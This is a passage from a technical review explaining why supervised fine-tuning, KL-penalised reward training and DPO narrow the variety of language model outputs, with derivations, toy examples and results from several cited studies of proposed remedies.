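TOFU recovers more than half of the lost variety with a small drop in quality. Klypa and Cherednichenko take the gains from focal loss and GEM as support for their two causes, ignorance and forgetting. This support is indirect because both losses also do less to raise the probability of tokens that are already likely, which would make a model's output more varied even without ignorance or forgetting.

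The drawback is clearer in mathematics. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, a set of school problems, TOFU raised pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, from 81.7% to 88.0%. But the average share of correct answers fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. This helps if a checker can pick out the correct answer, but a user who sees a single attempt gets a wrong answer more often. TOFU scored close to cross-entropy on factual tests and did not make the models with existing safety training more likely to comply with harmful requests.

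In mathematics, some tokens have no good alternatives. After "5 × 3 =", any answer other than 15 is wrong. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) therefore encourages variety only at positions where several continuations seem plausible, which it identifies by checking that the model's two most likely tokens together hold relatively little probability. In the best-performing version, about 30% of positions qualify. At these positions, the method adds a penalty of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$ to the cross-entropy loss, where $p$ is the probability of the demonstrated token. The penalty slows the concentration of probability but doesn't stop it. At $p=0.9$ it cancels 72% of the upward push from cross-entropy, but the combined loss is still lowest at $p=1$.

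On competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a Self-BLEU of 35.57 after SED-SFT, compared with 43.12 after training with cross-entropy. Average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks was at first slightly lower with SED-SFT than with cross-entropy, by 0.21 points for that model and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. After further training with verifiable rewards, for which a narrow model can be a poor starting point, the SED-SFT versions finished 2.06 and 1.20 points ahead. The GEM versions finished 2.99 and 0.54 points behind cross-entropy, which suggests that GEM's success in chat and programming does not transfer automatically to mathematics.

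SED-SFT's advantage also depends on its settings. For the Llama model, the final average was 37.71 with the penalty on about 30% of positions, but 35.73 at 50% and 35.68 at 20%, both close to the 35.65 from cross-entropy. At 80% the average was 34.18, so encouraging variety at too many positions gave a worse result than cross-entropy alone.

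## How maximising reward narrows a model

Demonstrations from many people show a model how often each answer occurs. A reward scores one answer at a time and does not indicate how often the model should give it, so reward training can reduce the variety of a model's answers even when the reward is accurate and the optimisation is flawless.

Without a KL penalty, the objective is the average reward, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so a policy reaches the maximum only by putting all its probability on top-scoring answers. Suppose a user asks for a gift idea, and a model suggests a book, a plant or a scarf with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the rewards are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, the model's average reward is 1.03. Suggesting the plant every time earns 1.1, and any mixture earns less. If several answers tied for the highest reward, any split of probability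 among them would be optimal, including putting all of it on one answer.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it does not come from poor exploration or a bad reward. A learner that tried every possible text equally often would still end up producing only the highest-reward one, and people would not want such a model even if that text really were the best.

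### The optimum with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective with its KL penalty is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, gives one:

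$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big),\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. At $\pi^*$, the reward minus the penalty $\beta\log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ is the same for every answer, so moving probability between answers does not improve the objective.

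In the gift example at $\beta=0.05$, the plant's reward is 0.1 higher than that of the other two gifts, which multiplies its weight by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, relative to theirs. The weights are then 0.5, 2.22 and 0.2, and dividing each by their total gives the probabilities in the table.

| | Book | Plant | Scarf | Effective number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 1.030 |
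| $\beta=0.5$ | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 2.82 | 1.034 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 2.00 | 1.076 |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 0.00008 | 0.9999 | 0.00003 | 1.00 | 1.100 |

At $\beta=0.5$ variety goes up very slightly, because the reward favours an answer that was less common than the book. Reward training does not have to narrow a model, but it does once $\beta$ is small compared with the gaps between rewards. Because only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward. A gap of 0.1 may not reflect a real difference in quality, since typicality bias (raters' preference for familiar text) or an error in the reward model can also produce one.

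The book and the scarf have equal rewards, and the book stays 2.5 times as likely as the scarf in every row. The penalty preserves whatever imbalance the reference model had between equally good answers.

### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret $\pi^*$ as the result of a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the strength of the evidence for each text, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. For example, suppose the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta=1$. If one text has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another has a 30% chance, the update triples the odds of the first against the second. The posterior is then what the reference model would write, given that the text is inoffensive.

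In their view, this explains why RLHF keeps much of the original model's fluency and diversity. It does keep more of them than maximising reward alone would. But strong evidence can make a posterior very narrow, and a small $\beta$ artificially strengthens the evidence. At $\beta=0.05$, the threefold factor becomes $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion, as if there had been twenty independent observations in agreement instead of one.

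The Bayesian reading also distinguishes two ways training can go wrong, both of which can reduce variety. The developer can choose a bad target, or the algorithm can fail to reach a good one.

### Narrow targets

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target. They compare two answers under the optimum, where $Z$ cancels:

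$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The odds of one response over another grow exponentially with the gap in their rewards. At $\beta=0.001$, a common setting, a lead of 0.1 multiplies those odds by more than $10^{43}$. This is the result of perfect optimisation, so more data or computation would only bring the model closer to it.

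Reward model scores rarely tie, so even trivial differences can have this effect in RLHF. With verifiable rewards, every correct answer scores 1, so the last term is zero when two correct answers are compared. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by a familiar method 30% of the time, by an unusual method 2% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. With a small $\beta$, the optimum is about 94% familiar and 6% unusual, with almost no errors. The familiar method remains fifteen times as likely as the unusual one for any value of $\beta$.

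GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as diverse only if every high-reward answer has high probability. The 94–6 policy fails that test, but it hasn't lost any variety among correct solutions. The optimal policy under a checker only keeps the imbalance already in the reference model, whereas a reward model can create a new one, so the word "collapse" suits the reward model case better.

If the rarer answer has the higher reward, which one dominates depends on $\beta$. The two are equally likely when the reward gap equals $\beta$ times the gap in log-probability under the reference model. For the plant and the book, this happens at a $\beta$ of about 0.2. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the rule in a simulation with two peaks. It predicted a switch at $\beta = 0.132$, and the trained policies switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

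### Forward KL as a penalty

Because reverse KL charges little for a lost peak, an obvious remedy is to penalise the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, instead. GX-Chen and colleagues show why this doesn't restore variety. A flexible model can reach the optimum under either penalty, so what matters is the shape of the optimum. For the forward penalty it is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

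where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the gift example at $\beta=0.05$, the formula gives 0.21, 0.71 and 0.08, nearly as concentrated as before. Equal rewards again preserve the reference model's ratios.

Maximising reward with a forward KL penalty also differs from SFT, which minimises forward KL to a fixed target. Using $\pi^*$ as that target would require fine-tuning on samples from $\pi^*$, which are generally intractable to draw. Methods that fine-tune on a model's high-scoring answers approximate this.

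Rare answers keep more probability under the forward penalty, though. At $\beta=0.001$, the book has a probability of 0.5%, compared with less than one in $10^{43}$ under the reverse penalty. A user would notice little difference, but later training could raise the probability of an answer that still appears once in 200 samples.

### Changing the rewards to flatten the target

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), keeps the penalty and changes the rewards. The developer sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good answer. In each batch, the algorithm picks as its anchor, $z$, the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards, and every good answer gets

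$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

The bonus for rarity cancels the reference model's imbalance, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. With $\tau=1.0$ and $\beta=0.05$, the book is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.0, while the plant gets 1.026 and the scarf gets 1.046. The optimal model then suggests each a third of the time. The plant's original lead disappears, so $\tau$ determines which differences in quality the model should ignore. The target is uniform over texts, so an idea with many good wordings still gets a larger share than an idea with few.

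In one experiment with a verifiable reward, researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary KL-penalised training at a range of $\beta$ values, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs gave both about equally often and still learned the required format.

Another experiment used a reward model, as in RLHF. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and tested it on a separate set of open-ended prompts. The comparison methods, GRPO and RLOO, score each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

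| | Score from training reward model | Score from another reward model | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

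MARA's good result on the second reward model is weak evidence about variety, because the standard errors in the last column are about 0.25 and ordinary reward training had barely reduced the number of kinds of answer, so there was little collapse to prevent. Embedding distance fell under every method. On two drug-design tasks with automatic scores, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, an established method, but the number of structurally different groups was not consistently higher.

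The number task also shows that a narrow target only partly explains the collapse. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model already favoured, but at least one settled on 2. The optimum can't account for a run settling on 2, because it keeps the reference model's order between two equally rewarded answers. Something in the training process must have narrowed any run that settled on 2.

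### How training favours frequent answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism. They group answers by outcome, such as the final result of a calculation, and consider a policy that picks outcomes directly from a set of logits. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. If training follows the exact gradient of average reward, then

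$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

The probabilities appear because the policy learns only from what it samples, and it samples likely outcomes more often. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage but one is more likely, that one therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other. The paper's abstract omits the probabilities and describes the change as linear in the reward difference.

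Suppose a model reaches one correct outcome 40% of the time, another correct outcome 20% of the time, and a wrong outcome the remaining 40%. The table gives the exact solution of the equation when the reward is 1 for either correct outcome and 0 for the wrong one.

| Wrong | Frequent correct outcome | Rare correct outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 69% | 21% | 3.2 |
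| 1% | 88% | 11% | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 4% | 23 |

A policy that only stopped making errors would have kept the ratio at 2. The extra narrowing doesn't raise average reward, because every mixture of the two correct outcomes scores the same.

In this idealised setting, maximising average reward alone makes collapse inevitable, as Sinha and colleagues conclude, although progress towards it slows as errors become rare and advantages shrink. They also apply this conclusion to training with a KL penalty, where it doesn't hold because the penalty changes the objective and the new optimum has a finite ratio. Still, the penalty is weak until late in training. At $\beta=0.001$, moving from 2:1 to 8:1 makes the two outcomes' penalties differ by only 0.0014, while the advantage of a correct answer at a 1% error rate is 0.01.

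The number of routes to an outcome also affects how often a model chooses it. In a grid with two equally rewarded end points, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but later went to the first nearly every time. A conclusion that a language model can reach in many wordings may have a similar advantage.

The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. This cancels the frequency factor, so the policy converges to a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The algorithm estimates each probability from the current group of sampled answers. If one correct outcome appears 12 times in a group of 16 and another appears 4 times, their rewards of 1 become 1.33 and 4.

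Sinha and colleagues tested this by training Gemma-3 4B with verifiable rewards on problems that have a complete list of valid answers. They measured how much of the list the model could find.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's in chat, on tasks chosen to have many right answers, but they depend on the settings. The 43.9% for causal graphs comes from the best of fifteen combinations of group size and clipping, and with groups of four the method found only 17.6%. The drug-design results are harder to interpret because the baseline runs evidently differed a great deal. On the stricter task, REINVENT found about one molecule above a score of 0.80 and the new method found 1,478, but GX-Chen and colleagues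 reported 5,433 for REINVENT on the task of the same name.

The method also needs a way to recognise when two answers have the same outcome. A checker can do this for graphs. In open-ended writing, all 16 texts in a group may be different. Each then has a frequency of 1/16, so the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number. Making the target proportional to reward also causes a problem with a reward model, because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged but makes the new target almost uniform.

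### Errors in the value estimate

In practice, gradients are not exact. PPO, the algorithm in OpenAI's original recipe, has to estimate the average reward. This estimate is called the value, $v$, and PPO reinforces an answer by its reward minus $v$. Einhorn and Turner (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, argue that this subtraction lets a single kind of reward push a policy without limit.

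In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which gets a reward of 1, or "party", which gets 0.5. The model starts with equal probabilities for the two completions and $v=0$. Each update adds the advantage to the logit of the sampled completion, then sets $v$ to the latest reward.

| Completion drawn | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards | $v$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
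| wedding | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| party | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| party | 0 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| wedding | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 |

Each time the model returns to "wedding" after a "party", it gets another 0.5 in reward, so the probability of "wedding" approaches 1. With a KL penalty at $\beta=1$, the optimal probability would be 0.62.

The same update can make the model favour one of two equally good answers. If both completions earned a reward of 1, the first one drawn would gain a full logit because $v$ started too low. After that, $v$ would be correct and every advantage would be zero, so the model would stay at 73–27 in favour of whichever completion was drawn first.

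Einhorn and Turner propose subtracting an estimate for the sampled completion instead of the overall $v$. In the toy example, each completion's logit then rises by a total equal to its reward, which leads exactly to $\pi^*$ at $\beta=1$. They tested this on a small transformer playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. PPO quickly settled on one strategy. The modified version kept a mixture, but its results varied between runs and may have been drifting towards equal probabilities rather than the predicted ones.

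One commenter replied that the definition of advantage is sound and that the fixed learning rate for $v$ causes the oscillation. Turner answered that the modified version converges even with a fixed rate. The commenter has a point about the cause. Even with a perfect $v$, "wedding" would keep a positive advantage for as long as "party" had any probability left, so training would still push the probability of "party" towards zero. The collapse in the example thus follows from maximising average reward without a penalty. Errors in $v$ matter more for ties and for penalised training, where they can narrow a model even though the objective does not favour narrowing. How much they contribute in large models is unknown, and Turner noted in the post that later evidence made RLHF seem less responsible for mode collapse than it had seemed at the time of the draft.

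### Sampling noise

Noise can narrow a policy even if the value estimate is perfect and no answer is better than another. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, analyse a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every answer. To a close approximation, each answer's probability is as likely to rise as to fall, and the average change is zero. The expected entropy still falls, provided that entropy is a concave function of the parameters over the range of each update. This is because random steps away from an even split reduce entropy more than steps towards one increase it.

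Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gives two answers equally often, and each round of training resets its probabilities to the answers' frequencies in ten samples. The chance that two new answers differ starts at 0.5 and falls by 10% per round on average, to 0.17 after ten rounds. Real training makes far smaller updates, but many more of them.

Huang, Yan and colleagues also tried giving every answer a reward of −1. Their theorem predicts that expected entropy still falls, through rare but large drops, even though this reward punishes common answers most often and so should spread probability out. They observed such drops. Their remedy for reward training penalises only changes in the relative odds among correct answers, so the policy can still move probability away from wrong ones.

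### Probabilities above zero

With the KL penalty, $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can give, because the exponential of a finite reward is positive. The penalty also discourages making an answer rarer than it was under the reference model. Below that level, the answer's term $-\beta\log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ becomes a bonus, which grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero.

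Both points are correct, but neither does much to preserve variety in practice. At $\beta=0.01$, the scarf in the gift example has a probability above zero but appears only about once in 33,000 answers. Even at $\beta=0.05$, top-p sampling at 0.9 would remove it if each suggestion were a single token, because the plant and the book cover 93% of the probability. Whole texts start from much lower probabilities than the three gift ideas. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that sequence probabilities in language models are usually nonzero but can be "astronomically small".

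The growing bonus is also limited in practice because the policy must sample an answer to receive it. If the scarf's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.0000002, the bonus at $\beta=0.001$ is about 0.014, and the model needs five million samples on average to receive it once. Small reward gaps elsewhere will have a larger effect long before then.

A policy can also have a low KL from the reference model and still lose much of that model's range. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that $\pi^*$ is the policy nearest to the reference model, in reverse KL, among all policies whose average reward is at least as high. Even so, $\pi^*$ may have dropped most of the acceptable answers.

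Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured both KL divergences in training with verifiable rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its accuracy on competition problems peaked, then continued training with that version as the reference model. A larger $\beta$ sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL, which is high when the policy has lost answers the reference model gives, fell much more slowly. To address the sampling problem directly, they added one correct answer from the reference model to each group of training samples, so that the policy kept learning from solutions it might no longer produce on its own. This prevented the decline in accuracy that followed the peak in ordinary training.

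Many developers use a weaker KL penalty than these examples assume, or none. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a $\beta$ of 0.001, and DAPO, a popular algorithm for training on verifiable rewards, omits the penalty.

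## What human preference data adds to the narrowing

When $\beta$ is small, a slight difference in reward produces a large difference in probability. In RLHF the differences in reward come from people's judgements, so the raters' habits can narrow a policy even when the reward model fits those judgements perfectly and the optimiser makes no errors.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of mode collapse to typicality bias. They draw on psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure and that they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. They build the bias into the reward:

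$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, its log-probability under a base model is a proxy for familiarity, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The familiarity term contributes $\exp(\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta)$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, and therefore

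$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the book, the plant and the scarf are equally useful gift ideas, an unbiased reward would leave the book 2.5 times as likely as the scarf at any $\beta$. With the bias, the ratio rises as the exponent rises.

| Bias at $\beta=0.05$ | Exponent | Book | Plant | Scarf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
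| $\alpha=0$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| $\alpha=0.05$ | 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| $\alpha=0.25$ | 6 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Among equally useful answers, the bias toward familiar ones has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a lower temperature. It matters most in creative writing, where many answers are about equally good and raters can favor the more familiar one.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the answer that was more likely under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

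These estimates are good evidence that the bias exists, but they can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If one of two 200-token answers has a log-probability 0.1 higher per token, the measured bias at $\alpha=0.57$ is worth 0.057 points of reward, and the formula would make it 200 times as large. If the reward model uses the same scale, 0.057 points is still a strong effect, multiplying the odds of the more familiar answer by about 3 at $\beta=0.05$ and by about 300 at $\beta=0.01$. Some of the measured bias may also reflect real quality, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a base model may well assign the clearer one a higher probability.

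Demonstrations from more people bring a model trained to copy them closer to human variety. More preference labels would not help in this way, because they only give a more exact estimate of what raters prefer, including their bias. Skobelev and colleagues accept this point about preference training, although they defend copying against the charge that it inherently narrows a model.

### Judging one answer at a time

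A reward model's score for an answer cannot depend on how often the policy has already given that answer. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, pointed out that people's preferences do depend on this, because many copies of a model answer at the same time. For example, a joke may deserve a high score the first time and a low one the fiftieth.

Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, asked what a labeller should do with the prompt "give me a random number between 1 and 10". Both 7 and 4 are fine answers, so the fault in a model that always answers 7 is visible only across many answers. If a hundred labellers each pick a number at random, a model trained on their demonstrations will learn to spread its answers. If labellers score answers instead, the best they can do is rate all ten numbers equally, and a policy that always gives 7 then earns as much reward as one that varies.

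Even that tie is hard to learn. Christiano expected that a model trained this way could still reach a sensible random strategy in the limit, but might need orders of magnitude more labels. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the reward model scores 7 higher than 4 by 0.03 because of chance variation in the labels. At $\beta=0.01$, this multiplies the odds of 7 over 4 by 20. Reducing the error to 0.003 would lower the factor to 1.35, but would take a hundred times as many labels, because random error shrinks only with the square root of their number.

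For some questions, the user needs the same answer every time. If a model estimates an 80% chance that a claim is true, answering "probably" every time is better than answering "yes" four times out of five. Scoring each answer on its own works for such questions but fails when the user wants a random draw or a new idea on each request.

### One score for raters who disagree

A reward model also has to turn a divided vote into a single number. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other, the standard fitting method sets the gap between their scores at $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. The gap records the split accurately, but the policy does not reproduce it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that the optimal policy is

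$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. At $\beta=0.1$, the four-to-one majority becomes $4^{10}$ to one. If the reference model had no preference between the answers, the policy gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

The main example is a question about the best way to reduce income inequality, where 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. Raising these shares to the tenth power and rescaling them to total 100% gives the minimum wage about 99.996%. The same arithmetic applies to methods of solving a problem. If 60% of the preferred solutions in geometry use one technique and 40% use another, the first ends up with about 98%, which is a disadvantage on problems that only the second can solve.

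Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the narrowing, but the raters' disagreement matters too, because its cause determines whether the narrowing is harmful. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, raters disagree in 37% of cases. Researchers attribute much of this to random error. Following the majority removes mistakes when the disagreement comes from error, but it removes the minority's answers when raters have different tastes or political views.

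One proposal is to record who gave each label and train the model with that identity in the prompt. Developers could then prompt the model to answer as a specific rater or an invented one. A model trained on the different random numbers picked by a hundred raters would have no single number to give for an invented 101st rater.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Stories illustrate the narrowing and how hard it is to trace to its source. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo and three commercial models, GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, for a story. They used five slightly different prompts 1,000 times each per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara and professions such as clockmaker and librarian. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%.

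Only OLMo 3's training data were open to inspection. The table compares how often three of the words occur per million words of text.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in web data | Fiction in post-training data | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The two names are far more common in the post-training stories than in novels or on the web, and much more common still in the models' output. When Hamilton and Mimno split the post-training stories by stage, they found at least one of the 11 words in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the preferred stories in the DPO data and 10.9% of the stories used for reinforcement learning. In all, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of these words. They conclude that small preference data sets, combined with powerful training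 algorithms, can have a disproportionate effect.

The evidence linking these words to preference data is suggestive but incomplete. The SFT set contains 2,092 of the stories with these words, against 548 in the DPO set, because it is much larger. DPO also trains on the differences between preferred and rejected answers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred ones. If the name Elias is just as common in the rejected stories, those pairs would not train the model to favour it. They also did not retrain a model without the stories, which would test the link directly. Preference data also need not come from human judges. The words appear in 13.8% of the stories from UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from an AI system.

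Typicality bias alone explains the pattern poorly, since it should favour names that are common in the base model's training text, and Elias is rare there. Hamilton and Mimno note that much of the fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data is fan fiction or has adult content. They suggest that if alignment teaches a model to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual material, gentle stories about lighthouse keepers may be among the few safe patterns left. They leave testing this to later work.

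Removing the overused words would probably not be enough to restore variety. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that when a prompt banned the usual names, the models concentrated on new ones. Models also overuse words outside fiction. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a Llama base model with its instruction-tuned version on continuations of 9,853 medical abstracts. The words that the tuned version overused relative to the base model overlapped considerably with those it overused relative to human writers. Learning from human feedback is the most plausible cause according to the study, although the tuned version had also been through SFT.

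### How DPO takes probability from words nobody rejected

DPO can reduce the range of words a model uses even if the preferences contain no bias. Half of each update makes the rejected answer less likely, which is the copying update in reverse. Suppose four possible tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rejected answer contains the last. A step of size 1 lowers that token's logit by 0.9 and raises the other three by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so the probabilities become 0.46, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.03. The most likely token has gained most, and the third has lost probability although no rater objected to it. Ren and Sutherland described this squeezing effect in 2025.

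The other half of the update, which favours the preferred answer, offers limited protection because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. The loss is the same whether the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 15 and the rejected answer's falls by 20, or the preferred answer's rises by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 3. When both fall, a lot of probability has moved to text that appears in neither answer.

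Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, traced how preference training can lead a model to favour one token everywhere. Before choosing a token, a model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and converts it into a score, or logit, for each possible token. Preference training shifted the hidden states by nearly the same amount for preferred and rejected answers and across prompts. In four runs that later broke down, this shared shift lowered the log-probability of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3, so the loss did little to stop it. If the shift happens to raise one token's logit enough, that token overtakes the model's normal choices regardless of the prompt.

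Llama-2-7B learned to rank the best of four responses first on 99.5% of unseen lists about driving situations, but its own output degenerated into repetitions of "textt", a fragment that the base model almost never used. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model caused the same collapse, while random shifts of equal size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the logits from the broken model reduced the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0%. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed with this ranking loss.

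Unlike ordinary DPO, though, that loss averages log-probability over tokens, and it keeps widening the gap between the two answers long after DPO would have nearly stopped. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback. The second column shows the gap in log-probability per token beyond which a loss has little further effect.

| Loss | Gap per token | Degenerate samples, usual training | Three times as much training |
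|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 99% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 2.4 | 0.7% | 80% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 1% |

SimPO is a DPO variant with no reference model. The shared shift also grew under DPO, but it spread over many tokens and never made one of them the most likely choice. The shift therefore explains outright breakdown under aggressive losses, while squeezing is the better candidate explanation for the milder loss of words in an ordinary DPO model. Developers can miss either effect if they track only how well a model ranks answers. Across 17 runs, the models that ranked unseen answers best tended to write the answers that two independent reward models scored lowest.

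### Rewarding variety among good answers

Since squeezing depends on which answers DPO rejects, one remedy is to choose the pairs differently. The standard practice is to pair the highest-scoring answer in a pool with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces an alternative, DivPO, which prefers the most unusual of the answers that score close to the best and rejects the most common of those that score close to the worst. A threshold sets how close the scores must be, and so how much quality a developer will give up for variety.

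In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated random character descriptions, each with a first name, a city and an occupation. Before further training, it named more than 10% of the characters Astrid. Across the three attributes, an average of 24.1% of the values were unique. DPO on freshly generated answers reduced this to 8.5%, and DivPO raised it to 54.1%. The "45.6%" improvement in the abstract is the difference between the DPO and DivPO figures in percentage points. The reward was an automatic check of the output's format, so raters' preferences did not contribute to the drop under DPO.

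The second task was to list five words for a story with a given title, and a reward model supplied the scores. DivPO produced 74.6% more unique words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. Its advantage in unique words shrank to 15% when the original Llama model wrote one-paragraph stories from these lists.

DivPO needs unusual answers to choose from, but a model that has already lost variety may not produce them. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) therefore also samples answers from the base model, has the instruction-tuned model rewrite them, and filters the results for safety and quality before building DPO pairs.

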